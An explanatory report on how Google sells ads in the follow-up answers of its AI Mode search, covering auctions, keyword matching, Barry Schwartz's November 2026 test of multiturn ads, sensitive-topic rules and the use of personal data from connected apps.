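# Ads in follow-up answers in Google's AI Mode

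## What AI Mode is and how Google sells ads in it

AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. A person asks a question in ordinary language, gets a written answer with links instead of the usual ranked list of results, and can ask a follow-up on the same page. Each question and its answer make one turn, so the opening question is turn 1 and the first follow-up is turn 2. Google has run ads in AI Mode since May 2025, at first as a small test. In October 2026 it announced "multiturn ads", its name for ads that appear with the answers to follow-up questions.

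Google launched AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, opened it to all US users that May and expanded it globally in October. It had more than 1 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of some ordinary results pages, had more than 2.5 billion, and Google did not disclose how many people use both. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* put AI Mode at 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, but a growth rate can't be calculated from a daily count and a monthly one. None of these figures separates people who ask one question from those who ask a second, the distinction that matters most for ads in follow-up answers.

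### From one question to one answer

Google's ranking systems first fetch relevant pages from its index of the web. A Gemini model, one of Google's large language models, then writes the answer, drawing on those pages as well as its training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

Before fetching, AI Mode performs a step that Google calls query fan-out. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), AI Mode issues several related searches at the same time, across subtopics and data sources, and then combines the results into one reply. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, a guide on the advertising news site PPC Land, repeats an example from Google's documentation in which someone asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" and the model generates searches about choosing a herbicide, removing weeds without chemicals and stopping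 them from coming back. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, gave the same account on a podcast in 2026.

One question can set off tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, according to Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search. That range is too wide to show how many a typical question sets off. When Google brought its Gemini 3 model into Search in November 2025, it said the fan-out could now run even more searches, according to a statement quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes, so the number has probably grown.

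AI Mode searches Google's shopping data as well as web pages. Rijo puts that data at more than 60 billion product listings. A question about coffee makers can therefore bring up products that nobody has paid Google to show. Unpaid products and links are called organic results, and organic products can appear in the same answer as paid ones.

Experiments that the agency DEJAN published in May 2025 suggested that AI Mode relies on FastSearch, an internal Google system that returns results faster than full Search but at lower quality. Google has not confirmed this. Google also often changes the model that writes the answers, with little notice, so two screenshots taken a few months apart may show answers from different models. In August 2026, trade reporters and independent testers still disagreed about which version of Gemini most users were getting.

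AI Mode uses a follow-up question together with the earlier one to form a more precise search. In Google's example, a person asks it to compare cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?", and the second answer is still about cats and dogs. This complicates advertising because a follow-up may not name a product. An advertiser can't tell what "Is there a cheaper one?" refers to without the question before it.

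Google warned in the same document that AI Mode can fail to carry context over correctly. After several follow-ups, it may lose some of the context or apply old context to a question that the user meant as a fresh start. These warnings date from the first experimental version in March 2025, and later models may well do better, but such errors could make it harder to show a relevant ad late in a conversation.

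Many people reach AI Mode from an AI Overview, which Google shows when its systems determine that a generated summary would help, typically for questions with no single right answer. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), Google began a worldwide test on 1 December 2025 that let phone users move straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode. The feature was official by late January 2026. *Bad News* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that phone users who tapped "Show more" on an AI Overview could type a follow-up question, which opened AI Mode with the context intact, so the first question they asked in AI Mode was already a follow-up.

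In July, Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. In October he told investors that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones and that one in five involves voice, images or documents, Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

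### Keywords, product feeds and auctions

Google has traditionally sold search ads by keyword, which works poorly for long, conversational questions. An advertiser picks words or phrases, and Google considers the ad when someone's search matches one of them closely enough. Google's *About keyword matching options* describes the match types an advertiser can choose from to set how close the match must be. Exact match covers searches with the same meaning or intent as the keyword. Phrase match covers searches that include the keyword's meaning, so a shop with the keyword "tennis shoes" might also reach someone looking for red tennis shoes in a wide fit. Broad match, the default, covers searches that are only related to the keyword, and Google may then consider the person's recent searches and the content of the advertiser's website. An advertiser can also block searches with negative keywords,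 as a hat company that sells no baseball hats might do with "baseball hats".

A matching ad still has to compete in an auction, which Google runs for every search. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds all the ads whose keywords match, removes those that target another country or that Google has disapproved, and then removes any whose Ad Rank is too low. Ad Rank, Google's score for an ad, depends on more than the bid, so the highest bidder can lose. The auction also determines the order of the remaining ads, though Google may show no ads at all, according to its *Auction* page. Google holds a separate auction for each ad location on the page, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads run different auctions for each ad location*, so one ad can appear in more than one place.

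The advertiser normally pays only when someone clicks. Suppose a shop's ad appears 1,000 times, 20 people click on it and the shop pays $30. The ad has 1,000 impressions, a click-through rate of 2% and a cost per click of $1.50. If one of the 20 buys a coffee maker for $120, the shop counts one conversion, and its return on ad spend, the value of the sales divided by the cost of the ads, is 4. The price of a click varies from auction to auction. According to Google, an advertiser with a much higher Ad Rank than its rivals is more certain to win but may also pay more per click. Many advertisers use Smart Bidding, Google software that sets a separate bid for each search.

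Retailers can advertise without choosing keywords. In a Shopping campaign, the retailer uploads a product feed, a structured list of what it sells, to Google's Merchant Center, and Google matches searches to the products on the list. The quality of the match depends heavily on the feed. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* advises keeping descriptions, prices, promotions and delivery terms up to date.

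Performance Max gives the advertiser less control. PPC Land's *Google brings AI Max to Shopping campaigns targeting conversational queries* describes it as a single automated campaign that spreads a budget across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover feed and Google's network of display ads. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and material such as text and images, and Google's software decides where the ads run. If the advertiser also has an ordinary Search campaign, that campaign takes priority when a search is identical to one of the advertiser's eligible keywords. Otherwise, the ad with the higher Ad Rank goes forward. Few people will type a three-line question that is identical to a keyword, so in AI Mode the choice between the two campaigns is likely to depend on Ad Rank in most cases.

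AI Max is a setting that an advertiser can switch on within a campaign. In Search campaigns, it matches ads to searches beyond the chosen keywords, rewrites headlines and descriptions to suit the search, and chooses which page of the advertiser's site the ad links to. Google extended it to Shopping campaigns on 30 April 2026. There it uses details in the product feed, such as fabric softness, to match products to questions. Google's *Adapt your Shopping campaigns to modern Search with AI Max* (2026) gives the example of a question about good clothes for lounging.

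Whether AI Max pays off for advertisers is less clear. Google reports that advertisers who turn it on in Search campaigns typically get 14% more conversions, or conversion value, at a similar cost or return. The firm Smarter Ecommerce analysed more than 250 retail campaigns in November 2025 and found that return on ad spend was 35% lower for conversions through AI Max than for those through traditional match types. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Google's internal figure leaves out retailers and Smarter Ecommerce looked only at retailers. Smarter Ecommerce's figure is therefore more relevant to the retailers who buy the product ads in AI Mode.

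Google says it requires broad match or some form of targeting without keywords because an ad inside an AI Overview has to be relevant to the answer as well as to the question. For example, a question about why a pool is green and how to clean it isn't obviously a shopping query, and few sellers of pool equipment would have thought to bid on it. But the AI Overview suggests vacuuming the pool, so Google can show ads for pool vacuums. Google's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it applies more strongly to a follow-up like "Is there a cheaper one?", though it also favours the products that leave most of the choices to Google.

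### Ads in AI Mode up to September 2026

Google (2025) announced the first test on 21 May 2025. Ads might appear, it said, "below and integrated into" AI Mode's answers where relevant. Its example was a person who asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. The answer gives a step-by-step guide, and an ad for a website builder may come with it. The person can then go on to ask about business ideas or a target audience, so follow-up questions were part of the picture from the start, though the post did not promise ads beside them. Advertisers with Performance Max, Shopping or broad-match Search campaigns were eligible without doing anything new. (Rijo dates the announcement of the tests to September 2025, but Google's own post is four months older.)

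By August 2025 Google was pitching the ads to agencies and brands, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pitching AI Mode Ads To Advertisers* (2025), which drew on slides obtained by the trade magazine AdAge. The slides covered text and shopping ads, in English, in the United States. That November, Oboh (2025) reported in *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* that Google had also told advertisers it would match ads to the whole conversation rather than a single query. Oboh was summarising the trade site Search Engine Land, whose industry contacts had begun to see the ads more often. Their sightings are decent evidence that the test had grown, but without a count they can't show by how much. On 8 December Google (2025) still listed ads in AI Mode as a US test.

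In January 2026 Google started a pilot called Direct Offers, which let brands such as Chewy and Gap show discounts to people considering a purchase. On 11 February it formally introduced shopping ads in AI Mode.

Google announced a larger batch of ad formats on 20 May in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). Two were for AI Mode: Conversational Discovery ads, whose text Gemini writes to fit the person's question, and Highlighted Answers, which are paid entries in a list of recommendations. Two more were for Search in general, including a chatbot inside an ad that answers questions about the advertiser. Google urged advertisers who wanted the full benefit of the new formats to use AI Max or Performance Max. Rijo goes further, treating one or the other as a requirement for AI search ads, which would be stricter than what Google described a year earlier.

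Users noticed the ads within days. Juozas Kaziukenas, a New York entrepreneur, asked AI Mode for coffee makers and found a sponsored product among the organic recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). He complained that Google had placed an ad in the middle of a conversation. Another person quoted in the article saw no reason to complain because ads are already everywhere.

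The new formats stayed in testing over the summer. In August, *Google AI Mode ads*, a guide from the search-advertising software company Adthena, described them as tests in the United States. Google's product page for advertisers, *Ads in AI Mode*, also called them tests.

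## What was seen in November 2026

On 28 October 2026 Google said it was extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and launching multiturn ads in the United States. The announcement was a blog post of fewer than 200 words by Shashi Thakur, the vice president in charge of Google's search ads. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) quotes most of the post.

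The ten countries are Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Google plans to add others before the end of 2026, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Counting the United States, AI Mode had ads in eleven countries at the start of November, out of the more than 200 countries and territories where people can use it. Rijo points out that Google brought ads in AI Overviews to the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, in December 2025.

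*Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the expansion covers ads in English. Google will reach only a small audience in Brazil and Mexico unless it adds Portuguese and Spanish. Businesses in the new countries that already advertise on Google Search can appear in AI Mode automatically, and they can't opt out of only AI Mode.

Multiturn ads are limited to the United States so far. Thakur wrote only one sentence about them, saying that Google was launching them to "allow ads in follow-up queries in AI Mode". This implies that ads had previously appeared only under the first answer. Thakur also wrote that people click on sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as on organic ones. That comparison presumably comes from ads under first answers, since multiturn ads were only just launching.

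Multiturn ads "show up on responses to follow-up user queries" as people go back and forth with AI Mode, Google told search journalist Barry Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*). Ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance", including across follow-up questions, according to a Google help page that Schwartz quoted on the day of the announcement (2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads*). *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who searches for a laptop, then asks AI Mode to narrow the options to models under $1,000, and sees ads with the second answer too.

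Google's definition of multiturn ads depends only on when an ad appears, so a text ad and a row of product cards would both count if they came with the answer to a follow-up. Google set no limit in either description on how many ads one conversation can hold or how late in it they can appear. It isn't clear whether an ad would count if it came with the first AI Mode answer for someone who arrived by typing a follow-up under an AI Overview, because the definition mentions only conversations with AI Mode.

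### Schwartz's conversation, turn by turn

Schwartz tried AI Mode on the afternoon of Friday 6 November, nine days after the announcement, and published the result on Monday 9 November. "Well, those ads seem live," he wrote. His post has one long screenshot, which covers two turns, and a short video. He did not describe the images in detail. That description comes from Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, published on 22 November.

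The first question was which foldable phone to get. In the screenshot, plus signs separate the question's words, as in a web address, so Schwartz may have opened AI Mode through a link instead of typing into its search box.

AI Mode replied with a list of five phones:

- Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 ($1,599.99)
- Apple's iPhone Duo ($1,999)
- Google's Pixel 11 Pro Fold ($1,649)
- Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8 ($33.34 a month for 36 months)
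- Motorola's Razr Fold ($1,899.99)

A table comparing phones followed, and then questions for the user, including "Are you currently using an iPhone or an Android?"

The ads came after all this, below a row of feedback icons and the standard warning that AI can make mistakes. They formed a sponsored carousel, a row of paid product cards under one "Sponsored" label, with the heading "You might consider these related products:". The first of its four cards was for a 2025 Motorola Razr+, reduced from $999.99 to $599.99. The other three were for Samsung phones sold by Samsung: a Galaxy Z Fold 8 at $1,599.99, the same phone with more storage at $2,199.99, and a Fold 8 Ultra at $2,099.99.

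The Fold 8 therefore appeared twice at the same price, once in the answer and once as an ad. The Razr+ appeared only as an ad. It cost half as much as the cheapest phone in the answer, the Flip 8, whose monthly payments add up to about $1,200. The ad might have helped a shopper on a budget, though the Razr+ averaged only 3.6 stars from 15 reviews, compared with 4.9 stars from more than 9,000 reviews for the Samsung models.

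Schwartz then typed "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?", which roughly answered AI Mode's question about his current phone. AI Mode replied that a case was "highly recommended". It listed two Apple cases, a plain one at $79 and a folio with a kickstand at $129, and named dbrand and Spigen as makers of rugged cases.

A second sponsored carousel appeared below that answer, also with four cards, bringing the total Schwartz had seen in two turns to eight paid products. This second carousel is the multiturn ad. It showed cases, and the first was a vegan leather one for the iPhone Duo, sold by Vyrloom for $45.99, which is $33 less than Apple's cheaper case.

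When the subject changed from phones to cases, so did the ads. This doesn't show that Google matched them to the whole conversation, as it told advertisers in 2025 that it would. The follow-up contained the words "iphones", "duo" and "case", which are enough to find a case for an iPhone Duo without the first question. A follow-up that didn't name the phone, such as "Does it need a case?", would have been a better test.

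### Fourth question or fourth follow-up?

Schwartz wrote that he tried more queries and saw "additional ads show up in the third and fourth follow-up queries". That sentence is the only evidence for ads this late in a conversation. He did not give the wording of those queries or describe the ads, and the screenshot stops after turn 2.

It's also unclear which turns he meant. The opening question is not a follow-up, so the fourth follow-up is the fifth question in a conversation. Rijo's headline has "fourth follow-up question", but the caption of the picture beneath it has "fourth question".

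Schwartz showed ads with the opening question and the first follow-up, then mentioned ads with the third and fourth follow-ups, but said nothing about the second. If he meant the third and fourth questions, ads appeared in all of the first four turns.

| Turn | Question | Evidence of ads, if he counted follow-ups | Evidence of ads, if he counted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opening question | Screenshot | Screenshot |
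| 2 | First follow-up | Screenshot | Screenshot |
| 3 | Second follow-up | None | His sentence |
| 4 | Third follow-up | His sentence | His sentence |
| 5 | Fourth follow-up | His sentence | None |

His wording supports the literal count, but the missing turn fits the loose one better. The safer claim is that an ad appeared at turn 4, since both counts put one there. This still assumes that the extra queries continued a single conversation, which is the natural reading of "follow-up", though he didn't say so explicitly.

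### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that Google shows ads under follow-up answers. Google said it would, and soon afterwards an experienced journalist published a screenshot and a video of the ads. The prices are in dollars and one card lists the seller as "Motorola - United States", which fits a US-only launch.

The evidence that these ads were new in November is weaker. Schwartz's post doesn't include a matching conversation from before 28 October in which the same follow-up brought no ads. The claim that they were new therefore relies on Google's statement that it was launching multiturn ads to allow ads in follow-up answers. There's no particular reason to doubt that statement, but Google had been testing ads in AI Mode for more than a year, and some users may have seen ads with follow-ups earlier without anyone reporting it.

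The screenshot shows a desktop browser with a "Sign in" button in the corner, so Schwartz was apparently not signed in to a Google account. That makes it less likely that Google picked the ads from his personal search history, which is probably unusual because he writes about Google's ads for a living. But a signed-out desktop session is a poor guide to what people see when they are signed in or on a phone.

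Later reports have added little. According to Rijo, PPC News Feed, an aggregator of advertising news, repeated Schwartz's findings on 19 November and described the ads as "fully operational in the U.S." This is much stronger than Schwartz's "seem live", and the aggregator had no new test to support it. Rijo's own article examines Schwartz's screenshot in valuable detail, but it isn't a second sighting.

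Other people's screenshots from the same weeks show how many ads a single answer can contain. Two days before the test, *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that AI Mode could show up to four ads for one query. Schwartz wasn't sure this was new, because ordinary Google results have officially had up to four since 2016. On 12 November, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described four sponsored placements in one answer, this time for local retailers. Both reports make it more plausible that a carousel of four ads was normal, but neither confirms that ads appear with follow-up answers. No second tester seems to have published an example of that by late November.

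These observations don't show how often multiturn ads appear, and Google has published no figure. If only 5% of conversations like Schwartz's had an ad with the first follow-up, one in twenty people who tried a single conversation would still see one. By the usual 95% standard in statistics, seeing an ad in one attempt is therefore compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%.

Even that range gives the test too much weight, because it assumes the conversation was chosen at random. Schwartz was looking for ads, and he asked about expensive phones and then an accessory, which many companies pay to advertise. He did not report how many conversations he tried or whether any had no ads. If his first few attempts had shown none, he might well have tried again without reporting them. The ads at later turns add little evidence because they aren't independent observations. They came from the same person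 on the same afternoon, and probably on the same subject.

The rate could also vary a great deal by subject. Google's condition of "commercial relevance" suggests that a conversation about foldable phones will show more ads than one about the French Revolution, but it is unclear how Google treats subjects in between. For a useful estimate, testers would need to fix a list of questions in advance, including some with no obvious product in them, ask the same follow-ups each time, and record every answer that came without an ad.

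## How an ad is chosen for a follow-up question

Suppose someone asks AI Mode which espresso machine would suit a small kitchen, reads the answer and then types "is it hard to clean?" The follow-up doesn't name a product or ask to buy one. Before an ad can appear, Google has to decide that the conversation is commercial enough, find ads that fit it, choose among them in an auction and set a price. Google has published rules for parts of this process, but it wrote most of them for AI Overviews and says little about follow-ups.

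### Deciding whether to show an ad

In the help page that Schwartz quoted, the commercial relevance condition covers conversations as well as single searches, so the question about cleaning could qualify because of the earlier question about espresso machines. Google doesn't define commercial relevance further.

According to an older, more specific version of the page, which covered only AI Overviews, Google looked for commercial intent, which could come from the answer, as in the green pool example. An answer about espresso machines might likewise recommend descaling tablets that the person had never heard of. It is fairly safe to infer that AI Mode works this way too, since Google now covers both products on the same help page.

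Google hasn't explained how its software recognises commercial intent. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes one way to do it, used in a commercial conversational advertising system, though there's no sign that Google uses this system. The first stage, called the Opportunity Gate, processes each turn in context and decides only whether to show ads. Fixed rules enforce policy and privacy requirements, and a trained model assesses whether an ad would help with the person's task. The gate allows ads if the person is planning a purchase or the assistant's answer has brought up concrete options. It blocks them if the subject is sensitive, the person only wants information or an ad would be disruptive. The developers trained the model on human judgments and treated an unwanted ad as an especially serious mistake.

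"Is it hard to clean?" would be a borderline case for a gate like this. The person wants information, but probably because they are thinking of buying a machine.

### Sensitive topics

Google keeps ads off some subjects, even when there is something to sell. *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reports that Google added a list of these subjects to its AI Overviews page in December 2025. The list named adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics, but ended with "and more", so advertisers couldn't tell exactly what else was excluded. It applied only to AI Overviews, though AI Mode may well have similar exclusions.

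Google has since loosened the healthcare exclusion. Citing the trade magazine Adweek, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* that in October 2026 Google began testing ads for certain pharmaceutical products, including prescription drugs, in AI Mode and AI Overviews in the United States. Google told Schwartz that its policies on drug ads hadn't changed recently and that it had only widened the test. Schwartz looked for the ads and found none, which suggests they were rare at that point, or at least hard to trigger.

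Follow-up questions make exclusions harder to apply because people change the subject. Someone might ask about chronic back pain and then about firm mattresses. If Google checks only the latest question, it would treat the mattress question as ordinary shopping. If it checks the whole conversation, the medical subject may still rule out ads. The worst combination for privacy would be to check only the latest question for sensitive subjects but use the whole conversation to choose ads. The user's back pain could then influence which mattress ad appears. Google hasn't said which approach it takes.

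### Matching ads to the question, the answer and the earlier turns

Google states in its documentation that it matches ads in AI Overviews to both the question and the answer. The main evidence that earlier turns affect ads in AI Mode is still Google's 2025 pitch to advertisers about using the whole conversation, which Oboh reported second-hand. On its help page, Google now refers to "a search or conversation", which is consistent with the pitch, but it doesn't explain how much weight an earlier turn gets, and Schwartz's phone-case test is inconclusive.

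Google documents which keywords can compete. It used to require broad match or targeting without keywords for ads inside AI Overviews, but it has relaxed that rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Serving Search Ads With Restrictive Match Types* (2026) reports that Google started what it called a "small experiment" with exact and phrase match in AI Mode in September 2026. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google to advertisers, said these keywords were eligible only where the user's intent was explicit and direct. On 28 October, Google rewrote its help page to allow them in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. The change went largely unnoticed until December, when Schwartz confirmed with Google that it was live (*Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*, 2026).

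Under the new rule, exact and phrase match keywords can compete much as they do in ordinary search when a question shows direct commercial intent, such as Google's example, "pool vacuum cleaners". They can't compete for what Google calls "contextual matching on broader exploratory questions". An advertiser quoted by Schwartz wrote that broad match, Performance Max and AI Max "are not required", but this is true only for direct questions.

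Nearly every kind of campaign is therefore eligible to show ads for a follow-up such as "espresso machine descaler." "Is it hard to clean?" looks exploratory, so ads from a shop that uses only exact match probably wouldn't appear.

"Is there a cheaper one?" is harder to classify because the person clearly wants to buy something but doesn't name it. The answer depends on whether Google judges the words as typed or a fuller version that includes the earlier turns. A change to Google's reports to advertisers suggests the fuller version. Since May 2026, according to PPC Land, a search term from AI Mode may appear in those reports as the intent Google inferred instead of the literal words. Some part of the ad system may therefore turn "is there a cheaper one?" into something like "cheap espresso machine", and an ad with that exact match keyword could then appear under a follow-up that doesn't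 contain it. But this is only indirect evidence of how matching works, because the change was to reports.

Using earlier turns can also bring in the wrong ads. Suppose the person writes "not De'Longhi, my last one broke" at turn 2 and asks about milk frothers at turn 3. A system that only collects topics from the conversation might show De'Longhi products because the brand was mentioned. Language models are good at recognizing that such a mention is a complaint, so Google could use one to leave those products out, but it has not published any commitment to do so.

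With Conversational Discovery ads, the text of the ad also changes to fit the question. In Google's example, someone asks for low-maintenance ways to make their home smell like a spa or a rainy forest. The text of an ad for a scent diffuser could then focus on how little upkeep the diffuser needs. Google hasn't said whether it scores such an ad before or after Gemini writes the text, which matters because text that fits the question better should attract more clicks.

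### Personal data

Google may also use information from outside the conversation. The Personal Intelligence feature lets AI Mode draw on data from a person's other Google apps. Google's privacy policy used to say without exception that it didn't show personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October 2026 has an exception for people who choose to make that data available to other Google services that support personalised ads, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026).

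The exception covers only AI Mode users who have turned on Personal Intelligence, which is open to people aged 18 or over who are signed in to a personal Google account. Users can disconnect their connected apps, but Sood (2026) pointed out in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that data Google has already saved may remain in their Search Services History.

Google has begun to use this permission, though reports differ on how far it has gone. *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos* (Dobler, 2026) describes a test of AI Mode ads that use hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) also links the policy change to ads in AI Mode. By 28 October, Schwartz was describing the ads as recently launched. Both descriptions may be right, since Google often uses the word "test" for ads that real users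 can see.

Google began connecting Wallet to AI Mode on 23 November, and Drive and the Gemini app were due to follow within weeks (Schenck, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*). The privacy policy therefore allowed for ads based on Drive content before people could connect Drive to AI Mode. The sentence with the exception names only Drive, Gmail and Photos, so it doesn't establish what Google may do with Wallet data.

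Google hasn't made public how any of this affects which ad it chooses. A Gmail receipt for a particular espresso machine could help Google find a filter that fits it, or raise its estimate that the person will click on ads for coffee products. The receipt may also affect ads indirectly, even if the ad system never uses the email. This would happen if Personal Intelligence led AI Mode to mention the machine in its answer and Google matched ads to that answer. This indirect effect is an inference from two documented practices, and Google could block it.

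### The auction and the price

Ads that fit the conversation still have to compete for places. For ads above and below an AI Overview, Google says it uses its existing auction, ranking system and signals. Ads inside an AI Overview must also be able to win the auction. Google hasn't published a separate account of the auction for follow-ups. However, it described the ads in October's pharmaceutical test as "standard text and Shopping ads", which suggests that AI Mode uses much the same auction.

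Google's help pages for advertisers give six factors in Ad Rank:

- the advertiser's bid
- the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, including the expected click-through rate and the ad's relevance to the search
- the Ad Rank thresholds, which are minimum scores that an ad must reach
- how competitive the auction is
- the context of the search, such as the person's location and device, the time, the search terms and the other results on the page
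- the expected effect of extras such as additional links, and of the ad's format

Google doesn't publish the formula or the weights. Its list of factors predates AI Mode and doesn't mention conversations, but earlier turns would fit under context and could also change the expected click-through rate.

This example, with invented numbers, shows why the highest bidder can lose. It uses the generalized second-price auction, which has dominated traditional search advertising, according to *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026). In a simple version, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its expected click-through rate. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays just enough per click to match the next-highest score. In the example, three companies compete for one place under the answer to "is it hard to clean?"

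| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected click-through rate | Score per showing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descaling tablets | $1.00 | 4% | 4 cents |
| Espresso machine | $2.00 | 1% | 2 cents |
| Cleaning brushes | $0.50 | 3% | 1.5 cents |

The tablet ad wins with half the espresso machine's bid because people who ask about cleaning are four times as likely to click on it. To match the machine's score of 2 cents, the tablet company needs to pay 2 cents divided by 4%, or 50 cents per click. Google can therefore expect to earn 2 cents each time it shows the ad. If there were a second place, the espresso machine ad would take it, and its advertiser would pay $1.50 per click, enough to match the brushes' score.

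Now suppose the person had asked "which one is easiest to clean?" The bids stay the same, but the question is now about choosing a machine, so the expected click-through rate of the machine ad rises to 3%. Its score becomes 6 cents, so it beats the ad for the tablets, and its advertiser pays about $1.33 per click. A few words in a follow-up can therefore change both the winner and the price, even when advertisers change nothing.

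Google's real auction departs from this rule in ways that are partly known. One difference is that it uses thresholds. If Google set a minimum score of 3 cents in the first example, only the tablets would qualify, and they would pay 75 cents per click instead of 50 because the price would depend on Google's minimum rather than a rival's score. Google also warns that a much higher Ad Rank may raise the price of a click, which doesn't fit the textbook rule if the competitors' scores stay the same.

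In August 2024, in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had adjusted its auctions to raise the prices of text ads. One adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, which gave the top bidder a reason to widen its lead by bidding more. The second-price rule is therefore a good guide to the logic of the auction but a poor predictor of what an advertiser will actually pay. The evidence in that case came from ordinary search, before AI Mode existed.

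The rule on exact and phrase match may also affect prices. If those keywords can't compete for exploratory questions, such questions will tend to have fewer bidders, which usually lowers the price unless the thresholds keep it from falling.

### When an ad makes someone leave

An ordinary search auction can treat each search as a separate sale. In a conversation, an ad that earns money at turn 2 may annoy the person enough that there is no turn 3. Google hasn't said whether or how it takes this into account, but the basic calculation is simple. An ad is worth showing if

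expected revenue now > fall in the chance of continuing × value of later turns

The value of later turns is what Google can expect to earn from the rest of the conversation if the person continues. Suppose the 2-cent ad from the espresso example cuts the chance of another question from 60% to 55%, and later turns are worth 3 cents. Showing the ad then costs Google 5% of 3 cents, or 0.15 cents, which is much less than the 2 cents it earns. These numbers are illustrative because Google hasn't published real ones.

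With these numbers, showing the ad would earn more than holding it back even if it drove everyone away. Without the ad, the rest of the conversation is worth only 60% of 3 cents, or 1.8 cents, which is less than the 2 cents the ad would earn now. If every turn offers the same revenue, holding an ad back never increases the revenue from a single conversation. Waiting at best leads to the same choice one turn later, when some people will have left.

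Google might still earn more by holding back an ad, partly because later turns may be worth much more. Someone who asks about cleaning at turn 2 may ask where to buy a $900 machine at turn 3. If the 2-cent ad causes the same 5-point fall in the chance of continuing, the later turns would have to be worth more than 40 cents for Google to hold it back. That is plausible for an expensive product but not for most conversations.

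Waiting can also lower the price. Google learns more about what the person wants from each answer, which helps it find a better match but may leave fewer advertisers competing. If the person says at turn 3 that they have already bought the machine, the machine ad drops out. The tablet ad still wins, but its closest rival is now the brush ad, and Google's expected revenue falls from 2 cents to 1.5. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) cites work on this timing problem that compares how advertisers would behave in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and in second-price auctions.

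The other reason is that an ad can do harm beyond the conversation. Suppose a person's future searches are worth $50 to Google, and the ad makes one person in a thousand stop using Google. The expected loss is 5 cents, more than twice what the ad earns. These figures are invented as well, but they show that a tiny effect on loyalty can matter more than a large effect on the next turn. The effect on loyalty is also much harder to measure, because Google would have to follow people for months to find it.

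A fall in the number of follow-ups isn't necessarily bad, either. A person who clicks on the tablets and buys them has left satisfied, and Google has been paid. To tell whether people stopped because they were satisfied or annoyed, Google would need to compare similar conversations with and without ads and look at what people did next.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports evidence from another market of the trade-off between ad revenue and conversions. The field experiment took place in a large Android app store in an Asian country, which places search ads above organic results and sells them in a second-price auction. Going from one ad to six raised revenue per user by 43% but cut total conversions per user by up to 5%. The researchers concluded that the number of ads should depend on the query and change over time, and they designed a system to do that.

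The app store isn't a close match for AI Mode. Its extra ads pushed organic results down the page, while the carousels in Schwartz's test came after the full answer, and converting is a different action from asking another question. The experiment makes it credible that extra ads make the experience worse for users, but it can't be used to estimate the 5-point fall in the espresso example.

### Auctions designed for generated answers

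The textbook auction assumes a page with fixed places for ads. A carousel under an answer still has them. A paid entry in a list of recommendations fits that assumption less well, and an ad that a model writes into its sentences has no fixed place. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes the second-price auction as inapplicable to ads built into generated text. That conclusion is too strong for the product cards people have seen under follow-ups in AI Mode, but it applies to some formats researchers are working on.

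In 2023, Google researcher Paul Dütting and colleagues proposed an auction in which advertisers bid to influence a text as a model writes it, piece by piece. Researchers have since suggested many other designs, but there's no evidence that Google uses any of them in AI Mode.

*LERA* (2026) describes one of the more practical methods. It first makes a quick, rough shortlist of ads by using numerical representations of text to compare the meaning of the conversation with the advertisers' offers. A second stage scores the shortlist more carefully, and the model then works the winning ad into its answer. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, as in the espresso example, where the tablets would have tied with the machine at a bid of 50 cents. The developers report better choices of ads and more satisfying dialogues, with a manageable delay.

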